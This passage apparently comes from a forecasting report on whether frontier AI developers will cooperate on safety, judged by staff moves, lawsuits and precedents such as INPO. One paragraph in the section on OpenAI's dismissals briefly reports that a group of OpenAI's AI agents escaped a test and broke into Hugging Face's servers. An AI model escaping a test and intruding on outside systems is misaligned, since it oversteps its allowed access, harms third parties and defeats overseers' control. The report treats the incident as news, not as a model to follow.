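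These are raw figures. After allowing for the companies' size, research spending, past alliances and technical similarity, Wagner and Goossen still found a link between hires and joint research. They estimate that two hires would raise a pair's yearly chance of joint research from 1.2% to about 1.8%, but this is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for development alliances as a whole is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and a formal test did not establish that development alliances and licences differ.

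Wagner and Goossen expected licences to differ from joint research because a licence is close to an ordinary sale. Joint research requires two companies to agree on their aims before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and they may interpret the same facts differently. Someone who has worked for both can explain each side to the other. A manager they interviewed described such people as mediators. Sharing safety findings with a rival, or designing a common test, seems closer to joint research than to a licence.

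Plans for an alliance might also lead to hiring, since two companies that already intend to work together may find it easier to exchange staff. Wagner and Goossen counted only hires made before the year of the alliance, but companies can plan further ahead than that. Wagner and Goossen therefore also used instruments, which are variables that should affect alliances only through hiring. One was the total number of inventors who changed employer across the industry, excluding moves between the two companies. A busy job market raises hiring between most pairs, whatever any one pair is planning. The estimate hardly changed (0.137 instead of 0.143).

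Their other instrument, the square of the pair's own hiring figure, is harder to defend. If companies' plans influence how many people they hire from each other, those plans also influence the square of that number. Wagner and Goossen acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common cause or reverse causation without something like an experiment.

Hires mattered less when the two companies already knew each other's technology. The researchers measured this familiarity by the overlap in patent citations, much as Stuart did for semiconductors. A company that works on the same problems as its rival can already judge what the rival is good at without a hire's help. The researchers estimate that the benefit of a hire disappears when a pair's familiarity is about one and a half standard deviations above average.

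Frontier developers probably belong at that end of the scale. They build similar models, read the same papers and test each other's products on the day of release. But they can't learn how a rival makes safety decisions this way, so a hire who knows that may still be useful.

Drug companies also have less to lose than AI developers when a researcher leaves. An executive told Wagner and Goossen that his company did not enforce non-compete clauses, because a departing inventor cannot take its patents along and may become a useful contact at the new employer. AI developers rely more on secrecy, and a researcher who leaves may know their valuable secrets. A move that leads to a research alliance between drug companies could therefore lead to a trade-secret suit between AI developers.

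### What a mover takes along

Dokko and Rosenkopf mainly studied people who changed employer while serving on standards committees. Their records covered 936 meetings of American wireless committees between 1991 and 2000, with 2,187 participants and 301 job moves. A company that hired somebody with many committee contacts became better connected and gained influence over the standards. The gain was smaller if the company already sent several people to the same meetings, because the newcomer then knew few people its staff didn't already know.

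Losing a well-connected person had no consistent effect on the old employer. Its remaining staff could often maintain the relationship, and friendships with former colleagues continue after someone changes jobs. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic therefore doesn't necessarily weaken OpenAI's links with other companies, and it may create a new one with Anthropic.

However, safety staff at two companies may trust each other completely even if the companies do not. One committee member told the researchers that people in private negotiations often said their stated position wasn't their own, but "just what the company that pays my salary tells me to do".

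### Counting moves between AI developers

Nobody publishes a full list of who has moved between the frontier developers. The best-known estimate comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In 2025 it calculated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

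These ratios show the direction of staff moves but not how many there were. Eight moves one way and one the other give the same ratio as 800 and 100, so a forecaster interested in contact between two companies needs the total. Engineers also far outnumber safety researchers, whose moves are more relevant to safety cooperation.

A count of safety staff could start with everyone who has written a safety paper for one of the five developers, and record where each person works every January. Each move should be checked by hand, as in the drug study. Using more than one source would also help. Dokko and Rosenkopf found 150 moves in the attendance lists and another 151 by searching patents, so either source alone would have missed about half. Their patent search mostly found inventors, and a search based on papers will similarly miss people who do safety work but never publish, such as staff who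 run internal monitoring.

The total must then be compared with the number expected by chance, as with joint papers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people leave OpenAI in a year for one of the other four developers, and that Anthropic does half of those four companies' hiring from rivals. About 30 of the 60 would be expected to join Anthropic even if the two companies had no special relationship, so only a number well above 30 would suggest one.

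The direction of staff moves may matter less for cooperation than for competition. If most people move from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains more employees who understand its rival than OpenAI does. But former colleagues know each other equally well, and either can call the other. It seems reasonable to add up moves in both directions and record the imbalance separately, since a very lopsided flow may be a sign of discontent at one of the companies.

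Several moves by senior safety staff might justify a ratio of about 1.2. This is lower than the 1.6 for drug companies because the developers already know each other's technology and because part of the drug companies' figure reflects other similarities.

### Moves that mislead

Some people change employer in protest. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly over disagreements about safety. Yet the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, so such departures do not necessarily mean that two employers are too hostile to cooperate. Shared worry about a danger may both cause a researcher to leave and give the two employers something to cooperate on.

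Staff moves are not a sign of goodwill between two developers when one is poaching from the other. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited a group of OpenAI's researchers for a new laboratory, and Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Staff who leave this way still know their old colleagues and can contact them, but the managers who would have to approve any cooperation may be angry. Moves by one or two people at a time, spread over several years, are probably better evidence that two developers will cooperate than the recruitment of a whole group at once.

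Very few moves between companies can also be a warning sign. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled the case and stopped the practice, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board while the agreement between the two companies was in force. A forecaster who counted only staff moves would have judged Apple and Google distant, although they were colluding against their own workers. A sudden stop in moves between two developers is therefore worth investigating if both are still hiring from other companies.

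Employment law also affects when a move appears in the records. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, but Britain allows them within limits. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind in London may therefore wait months before starting at a rival, and the move will appear in the records long after the decision. As with patent applications, a back-test should use the date the new job became public.

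Companies also limit what departing staff may say. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. Silence from someone who left before then is weak evidence of a friendly departure. Staff who leave now must still protect confidential information. These limits make the reasons for a move much harder to establish than the move itself.

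### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed some of the contact between companies that such records miss. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all signed the 41-author paper on monitoring models' reasoning. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

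The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies and denied mishandling sensitive information. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

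Korbak said he had been told that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing what the letter called "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

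OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust but did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and rivals would be unlikely to share dangerous findings with OpenAI if its staff passed them on without permission. But if the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished people for the kind of contact that safety cooperation depends on. Even if their account is wrong, employees who don't know what contact is allowed may stop calling their counterparts at other companies. That would reduce OpenAI's contact with all four rivals, so the episode gives no reason to rank one of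 those pairs above another.

It is also weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders want, because they were planning the Standards Authority with Anthropic and Google in the same weeks. Executives who negotiate cooperation with other companies may still distrust cooperation that their researchers arrange on their own.

Simply counting staff moves could lead a reader to mistake a loss of cooperation in this episode for a gain. If one of the three now joins Anthropic, the count will include one more link between Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI will have lost someone who was already working with other companies.

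## Reading lawsuits between developers

A lawsuit is the only one of the five traces that records a conflict, but it does not always make cooperation less likely. Companies also sue to get a licence or a better price, and some keep trading with the defendant throughout the case. Readers can therefore learn little about two companies' relationship from the number of cases between them, but may learn more from what each case is about and what the plaintiff wants.

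### Coding a case

American court filings are fairly easy to find, and many are on CourtListener, a free archive. As with patents, the search has to cover all of a developer's legal names. OpenAI appears in recent cases as OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and xAI as X.AI Corp. and SpaceXAI LLC.

| Item to record | Possible entries | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The company, its parent, its founder | A founder's grievance can outlast any commercial reason for it |
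| Who is sued | The rival, a former employee, or both | A company that sues only the employee has chosen to spare the rival |
| Subject | Patents, trade secrets, hiring, contracts, competition, corporate control | Rivals can license patents to each other, but can't share control of a company |
| What the plaintiff wants | Money, a licence, an end to some practice, the removal of leaders | The defendant may or may not be able to agree and stay in business |
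| Ending | Licence or new contract, settlement on secret terms, withdrawal, dismissal, judgment, still open | Some endings resolve the quarrel and others only close the file |
| Dealings meanwhile | Supply contracts, shared committees, joint statements | They show whether the two companies still talk |

Each entry needs a date, because a back-test can use only the rulings that judges had made by the date being tested. Filings from the same dispute should count once, as with Musk's suits against OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and in a federal court that August. Suits by outsiders, such as an antitrust claim by subscribers, don't belong in the count, because neither developer chose to bring them.

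A plain count of lawsuits can fail. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of developers later cooperate, and that no pair has more than one lawsuit.

| Kind of suit | Among the 20 that cooperate | Among the 80 that do not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get better terms | 4 (20%) | 8 (10%) | 2 |
| To defeat the rival | 1 (5%) | 12 (15%) | 0.33 |
| All suits | 5 (25%) | 20 (25%) | 1 |

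Both kinds of suit are informative here, and yet a forecaster who only counted suits would learn nothing.

How often the plaintiff sues also matters. Musk's social network, X, has sued advertisers and a media watchdog, among others, so one more suit by a Musk company is weaker evidence of a special quarrel with the defendant than a first suit by Anthropic against a rival would be.

### Musk's case over control of OpenAI

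Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. He told the court that he had donated about $38 million to OpenAI on the understanding that it would stay a transparent non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

Musk sought much more than compensation. He wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts and to make the company return billions in gains to the original charity, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Court Battle, Vows to Appeal Verdict* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he wanted to end OpenAI's for-profit status. The Decoder (2026) puts the value of the claim at $134 billion.

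On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off date differed by claim, as The American Bazaar explains. For the first claim it was 5 August 2021, exactly three years before the federal suit. The verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, and Musk promised to appeal, writing that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, not whether they had.

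The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains that a verdict on timing concerns when a court can hear a complaint and leaves open whether the complaint was right. A forecaster would therefore record the ending as "judgment on timing" and treat the dispute as unresolved. The verdict gave Musk a reason to regard the result as a technicality, whereas a verdict on the facts might have changed one side's mind, or at least its lawyers' estimate of the chances on appeal.

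It is also hard to imagine a settlement. Two sides can split a sum of money, but Altman either runs OpenAI or doesn't.

### xAI's case over trade secrets

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of luring its engineers away and urging them to take company secrets along. The complaint centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. In her words, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

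xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed that on 15 June, this time without another chance to amend. heise's *AI secrets* sets out her reasoning. xAI argued that OpenAI had prompted Li to reveal secrets by asking about his career in an interview, which she considered a routine question. A presentation Li had made included the words "confidential material", but xAI did not allege that he had used it when applying. And even if OpenAI had known that Li held stolen secrets and was making them available, passively receiving them would not have broken the law. The company would have had to seek them out, use them or pass them on.

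The case then became more bitter. Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July and that, within hours, OpenAI asked the judge to rule that the suit "should never have been filed" and to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. xAI filed its opening brief with the appeal court in August. In it, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), xAI accuses OpenAI of a coordinated campaign to obtain secrets through xAI's engineers and argues that Lin wrongly discounted supporting accounts from former staff. xAI's separate suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still going on after the June ruling.

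The eight departures would also appear in a count of staff moves, where they would raise the forecast of safety cooperation between OpenAI and xAI. But they also led to a lawsuit, which should lower that forecast. The two pieces of evidence are not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would be a mistake. When a group of hires leads to a lawsuit, the suit is the better guide to how the two managements get on, and the hires should carry little or no weight.

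### The case against Apple and OpenAI

X and xAI also sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, and Musk's companies alleged that Apple and OpenAI were conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots.

The claims against Apple ended on 14 September 2026. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss the claims with prejudice, which means the companies can't bring them again. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the claims against OpenAI continued.

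OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms of SpaceXAI's settlement with Apple, arguing that they might undermine the case against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The judge read the settlement privately and refused the request, finding the settlement irrelevant to the remaining claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. A forecaster therefore has to record the case against Apple as settled on unknown terms.

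This case comes close to a controlled comparison. The same plaintiffs brought the same complaint against two defendants in the same court, then resolved their dispute with only one of them, so the subject of the suit can't explain the difference. Apple doesn't sell a leading AI model and controls the iPhone's app store, which xAI needs, whereas OpenAI competes with xAI directly and Musk had already taken OpenAI to trial.

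### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, while the two companies were partners. It also sued OpenAI's hardware company, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Apple alleges that the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI design devices and told new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). In August, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

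Apple's case has moved faster than xAI's. On 13 October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some records early and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination, according to Levytam (2026), *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in the same month OpenAI accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to consider a counterclaim.

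Apple isn't one of the five frontier developers, so the case isn't included in the count of pairs. But it shows that a commercial partnership doesn't prevent a lawsuit. It also looks more like a negotiation than any of Musk's cases does. OpenAI could give Apple part of what it wanted without giving up its hardware business, and if OpenAI filed a counterclaim, the two companies could agree to drop their claims against each other.

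Lawsuits can also provide details missing from joint papers, patents and records of staff moves. In late October the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). If such documents become public, they will describe how a developer hires from a competitor in more detail than any online profile.

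### What the docket adds up to

| Case | Subject | Main demand | Result by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Corporate control | Remove its leaders, return gains to the charity | Jury found the claims too late; Musk promised an appeal |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Trade secrets, hiring | Damages, an end to any use of its secrets | Dismissed twice; on appeal |
| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | Competition | Damages, an end to the arrangement | Settled with Apple; open against OpenAI |
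| Apple v. OpenAI | Trade secrets, hiring | An end to any use of its secrets | Open; partial agreement in October |

None of these cases concerns patents. The first three all involve one of the ten pairs, OpenAI and xAI, and none of the other nine seems to have gone to court. If the outcome is planning the Standards Authority, the likelihood ratio of a suit is zero, because none of the three cooperating pairs has been in court and one of the other seven has. But xAI has no lawsuits with Anthropic, Google or Meta, and it isn't planning the Authority with them either. xAI has stayed out of nearly everything, and the suits are at most part of the reason. Knowing that a pair has no suit hardly helps predict cooperation, since 3 of the 9 such pairs cooperate (33%), compared with 3 of all 10 (30%).

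OpenAI and xAI were in litigation with each other when they signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's emergency motion in Texas. Signing is only step 1, and the president had invited them. It does suggest that two companies can sign the same document during a legal dispute if neither has to rely on the other.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

In May 2026, while Musk's case against OpenAI was in court, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which owned Anthropic's competitor xAI. SpaceX had bought xAI on 2 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026).

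SpaceX's total sales in the first quarter of 2026 were $4.69 billion, or about $1.56 billion a month (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The reported $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic would equal about 80% of that. SpaceX also had a practical reason to look for tenants. Lawler (2026), in *X ai*, cites reports that SpaceX rented out its Colossus 1 data centre after running into latency problems (delays in moving data).

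Musk's lawsuits were a very poor guide to whether xAI would deal with rival laboratories. His quarrel is with OpenAI in particular, and xAI went on to make a deal with OpenAI's main competitor. Musk may even have liked the idea of strengthening that company, though the money is enough to explain the deal.

A forecaster can still learn little about safety from the contract. Anthropic can pay SpaceX for computers without revealing how it tests its models or agreeing to a common standard. The deal counts as a commercial tie, with a ratio slightly above 1. Its main effect may be to give both companies more to lose from a future quarrel.

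### A brief that the companies did not sign

Some court papers show support between rivals. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the US government, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. The label came after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed an amicus brief (arguments offered to the court by people outside the case) in support of Anthropic.

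They signed as individuals. Neither OpenAI nor Google joined the brief as a company, though someone skimming the headlines could easily think so. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name.

If OpenAI and Google had signed the brief as companies, each would have risked angering the government, and perhaps losing contracts, to defend a competitor. That risk would make the brief a strong signal linking Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the same three that were planning a standards body six months later. The brief would then seem to predict cooperation perfectly, because it would appear in all three cooperating pairs and none of the other seven. But the signatories were staff, so the brief should not be coded as an act by either company. It resembles the 41-author paper on monitoring models' reasoning, in which staff of rival firms endorsed a shared opinion, and it deserves a similar ratio, barely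 above 1.

It does fit the common-cause explanation, because people at three companies evidently had the same worry. But their employers did not necessarily act on it. OpenAI announced a contract with the Defense Department on the day the government broke with Anthropic. Microsoft, the only large company that signed, is not one of the companies behind the Authority.

### Patent suits among chipmakers

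The idea that a lawsuit can be a form of bargaining comes mostly from the semiconductor industry. A single chip may use thousands of inventions that belong to many companies, so almost every manufacturer infringes somebody's patents. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) combined interviews with people in the industry and a study of 95 American chip companies from 1979 to 1995. The companies' patents per research dollar roughly doubled in the decade after 1982, although interviewees did not consider patents very useful for protecting inventions. Companies with expensive factories built up patents the fastest. They wanted something to trade when a rival threatened to sue, because a court order that closed a factory would cost them far more than a licence.

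Galasso (2012), in *Broad Cross-License Agreements and Persuasive Patent Litigation*, treats going to court as part of such a negotiation. A company that believes its patents are strong may have to litigate for a while to convince the other side, and the two then sign a licence covering all their patents.

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, sued Intel in May 1997 over Intel's processors. They had settled by October, when Intel agreed to buy Digital's chip factory for about $700 million and the two signed a ten-year patent cross-licence. Intel and its main rival, AMD, fought for much longer. They settled one series of cases in 1995, but AMD sued again in 2005, accusing Intel of paying computer makers to avoid AMD's chips. Intel paid $1.25 billion to settle in 2009, and the two companies renewed their cross-licence under the settlement. They had licensed patents to each other,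 on and off, since the 1970s.

A settlement is weak evidence of goodwill because most patent suits end in one. In *Enforcing Intellectual Property Rights*, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2001) found that about 95% of American patent suits settle before the end of a trial, most of them soon after filing. Their related work found that companies with many patents to trade were more likely to stay out of court in the first place.

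Frontier developers have little to trade in this way. xAI has no patents and Anthropic has hardly any of its own, so two of the five could not respond to a patent suit by countersuing over their own inventions. Google and Meta could follow the chip industry's pattern, but the cases that developers have brought so far don't fit it.

### The smartphone cases

Makers of smartphones and their parts fought over patents on several continents after 2009, and many of them remained each other's customers. Apple sued Samsung in April 2011, and they settled the last of their cases in June 2018. Samsung supplied Apple with parts throughout, including the screens for some of its most expensive phones. Apple sued the chipmaker Qualcomm in January 2017, and they settled in April 2019 with a six-year patent licence and a contract for Qualcomm to supply chips. Apple and Motorola, then owned by Google, dropped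 about 20 cases in 2014 without licensing anything to each other, and said they would work together on some areas of patent reform.

Paik and Zhu (2016), in *The Impact of Patent Wars on Firm Strategy*, found that as patent litigation increased, phone makers that were not involved shifted more of their business to countries with weak patent protection. The shift was largest among those with few patents.

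Suits between AI developers may also affect other developers. A company that reads about OpenAI copying 14 employees' devices for the Apple case may tell its researchers to be more careful about what they say to friends at other laboratories. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) found that when a semiconductor company had a reputation for suing, less of its knowledge spread to the companies that hired its inventors. A trade-secret suit might therefore lead researchers at Anthropic and Google to share less with each other even though neither company is a party to it, and a count of suits between each pair of developers would miss that effect.

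### Waymo and Uber

Waymo v. Uber is the closest precedent for a trade-secret suit between AI developers. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars and belongs to Google's parent company, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. The two settled in February 2018, in the first week of the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its own vehicles.

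In May 2023 Waymo and Uber announced a partnership that lets Uber's customers in Phoenix order rides in Waymo's cars. They later extended the arrangement to Austin and Atlanta.

Uber had changed a good deal by 2023, so this case doesn't show that hostility over a trade-secret suit fades with time alone. Uber dismissed Levandowski during the case, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned before the trial. Most importantly, Uber sold its self-driving business in December 2020. By 2023 it no longer competed with Waymo in developing the technology, and it had customers who could ride in Waymo's cars.

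None of this has happened between OpenAI and xAI. Altman and Musk still run their companies, which sell much the same product. If either company stopped building frontier models, the Waymo and Uber example would become much more encouraging, but cooperation between OpenAI and xAI would then matter less for safety.

The forecast's closing date also matters. A 2018 forecast that the two companies would not work together within three years would have been right, but the same forecast with a six-year limit would have been wrong. Most questions about AI safety have short deadlines, so a reconciliation in 2031 may be of little use.

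### Alliances after litigation

Famous examples are a poor sample because people remember enemies who became partners. *Friends and Foes* (Sytch and Tatarynowicz, 2014) is more systematic, tracking partnerships and lawsuits over patents and competition between biotechnology and drug companies from 1996 to 2006. Companies that had formed an alliance were more likely to form another and less likely to end up in court with each other. After a lawsuit, two companies were more likely to sue again and less likely to form an alliance. For drug companies, a lawsuit is therefore evidence against a future alliance, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

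This seems to conflict with the evidence from chips because drug and chip companies use patents for different purposes. A single patent may protect a drug that earns billions, so its owner sues to keep competitors off the market. A chip company usually sues for payment, since it needs its rivals' patents as much as they need its own. AI developers' secrets are more like drug patents. xAI, for example, would probably not want to license its training methods to OpenAI at any ordinary price.

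Sytch and Tatarynowicz also studied groups of three companies. They started from an old idea in social psychology, that people find it uncomfortable to be friends with two people who are enemies, and found that companies also tended to avoid such arrangements. Anthropic is in one, though, as a customer of SpaceX and a partner of OpenAI in safety testing. The tendency may still help to explain why xAI is outside the planned Authority. If xAI joined, the founding members would have to get it and OpenAI to work together, and keep one company's confidential findings out of the other's lawsuit.

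### Telling a break from a negotiation

The remedy a plaintiff seeks is probably the most useful feature of a suit, because a forecaster can read it on the day the suit is filed. Digital, Qualcomm and AMD all had disputes that money or a licence could settle. Polaroid sued Kodak over instant cameras in 1976, and that suit ended with Kodak out of the business and ordered to pay more than $900 million, which left the two companies nothing to negotiate. Musk's suit, which demands that OpenAI lose its leaders and its for-profit status, is of the same type as Polaroid's.

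If the companies keep doing business with each other during a lawsuit, as Apple and Samsung did, that is another good sign that the suit is part of a negotiation. The sign isn't conclusive, because even hostile companies may keep dealing with each other under a contract that neither can quickly leave.

The way a case ends is a less reliable sign of future cooperation. Nearly all patent suits settle, so a settlement reveals little, and companies that fight a case to a final ruling can still become partners. Oracle and Google fought for more than ten years over the code in Android phones, until the US Supreme Court decided for Google in 2021. Three years later, they agreed to offer Oracle's databases through Google's cloud service. The number of cases is the weakest sign, because one plaintiff can file several over the same grievance.

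These conclusions rest on a few well-known disputes and one study of drug companies, and none of this evidence measures cooperation on safety. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, worked together on safety during some 17 years of trade litigation between their governments. The following ratios are judgements. A patent suit between companies that still trade with each other deserves a ratio of about 1, a trade-secret suit against the rival itself might deserve 0.8, and a suit that seeks to remove the rival's leaders or break up its business might deserve about 0.5.

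For OpenAI and xAI, the forecaster should apply only the lowest of these ratios, rather than multiplying them together, because Musk is behind all three cases. With a base rate of 30%, a ratio of 0.5 lowers the forecast to about 18%. If Musk and his companies dropped their remaining claims against OpenAI for good, as they did with Apple, the forecaster should move the ratio most of the way back towards 1. A loss on appeal would not justify the same change, since the Waymo case suggests that opponents need new leaders or a new business, not just the end of a lawsuit, to become partners.

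## Industries whose rivals cooperated on safety

Boeing and Airbus kept working together on safety while their governments fought a long trade dispute. Companies in at least three other industries have also cooperated to reduce harm. American power companies inspect each other's nuclear plants, chemical makers jointly tested replacements for refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and companies that make DNA to order agreed to check what their customers were buying.

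These cases are closer to AI safety than the commercial alliances behind most of the likelihood ratios so far. But people remember them because the companies cooperated, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. Only the DNA companies' case is documented in enough detail to calculate a likelihood ratio. The other three can still show which ties came first, what prompted the companies to act, and whether anything became safer.

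### Nuclear power companies

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of May, many people in the industry had concluded that the utilities needed a way to help each other with safety. William Lee, chairman of the body they set up, explained this to federal regulators a year later. He admitted that the industry had equated obeying the rules with being safe (Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

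The new body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. *Our history*, an account of INPO's origins, says it formally started in December 1979 and describes it as a response to the presidential commission on the accident. But the planning began months before the commission reported, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* adds that the utilities incorporated INPO before the final report came out. So the utilities were reacting to the accident, and perhaps to fear of what the commission would recommend.

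The utilities already had one important tie through the Electric Power Research Institute, which they had funded together since the early 1970s. The institute helped with the technical response to the accident, and the National Academies record that Edwin Zebroski, a member of the institute's staff, directed a new centre that analysed what had gone wrong. There seems to be no record of joint papers, joint patents or staff moves between particular pairs of utilities before 1979.

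Dozens of utilities owned or were building nuclear reactors, but most had a monopoly in their own region, so they were not rivals in the ordinary sense. The first board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) included managers from Phoenix and Boston, whose companies could not have taken customers from each other.

Nuclear plant operators could still ruin each other's business, because a badly run plant in one state could turn voters and regulators against well-run plants everywhere. The title of Rees's standard book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared danger. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, and mentions a severe loss of public trust.

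INPO began 1980 with a budget of $11 million. By March it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and was testing its methods in trial inspections. Its teams looked at management, training, maintenance, emergency plans and the condition of the plant. INPO's president, a retired admiral named Eugene Wilkinson, wanted each team to include someone on loan for a year or two, who would then return to their utility having seen good and bad practice at many plants. These loans were part of the cooperation, so a forecaster who counted them as staff moves would not have had an advance sign of it.

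INPO membership is legally voluntary, but insurers make it hard to refuse. Lee told the regulators that INPO would eventually certify which utilities could insure themselves against the cost of buying replacement power after an accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute if one of them has a very costly accident.

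Safety at American plants has improved a great deal since 1979. Camacho reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. In 1998, researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

INPO's share of the credit is harder to judge. Every utility is a member, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that today's high levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does". But INPO's own Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the utilities, and some to their insurer and research institute, in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

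### Boeing and Airbus

Boeing and Airbus are much more direct rivals than the utilities were, since they make nearly all the world's large passenger jets and compete for the same orders. From October 2004 until a truce in June 2021, the United States and the European Union fought at the World Trade Organization over subsidies to the two companies.

Throughout that dispute, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) worked to prevent accidents. *CAST Safety Enhancements* gives its founding date as 1997 and its goal as an 80% cut in the risk of death on US commercial flights by 2007. A 2008 CAST overview lists both manufacturers as members but does not give the date Airbus joined. General Electric's seat also represented its two main rivals in jet engines, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. According to NASA, the other members include airlines, pilots' and controllers' unions, and government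 agencies from the United States, Canada and Europe.

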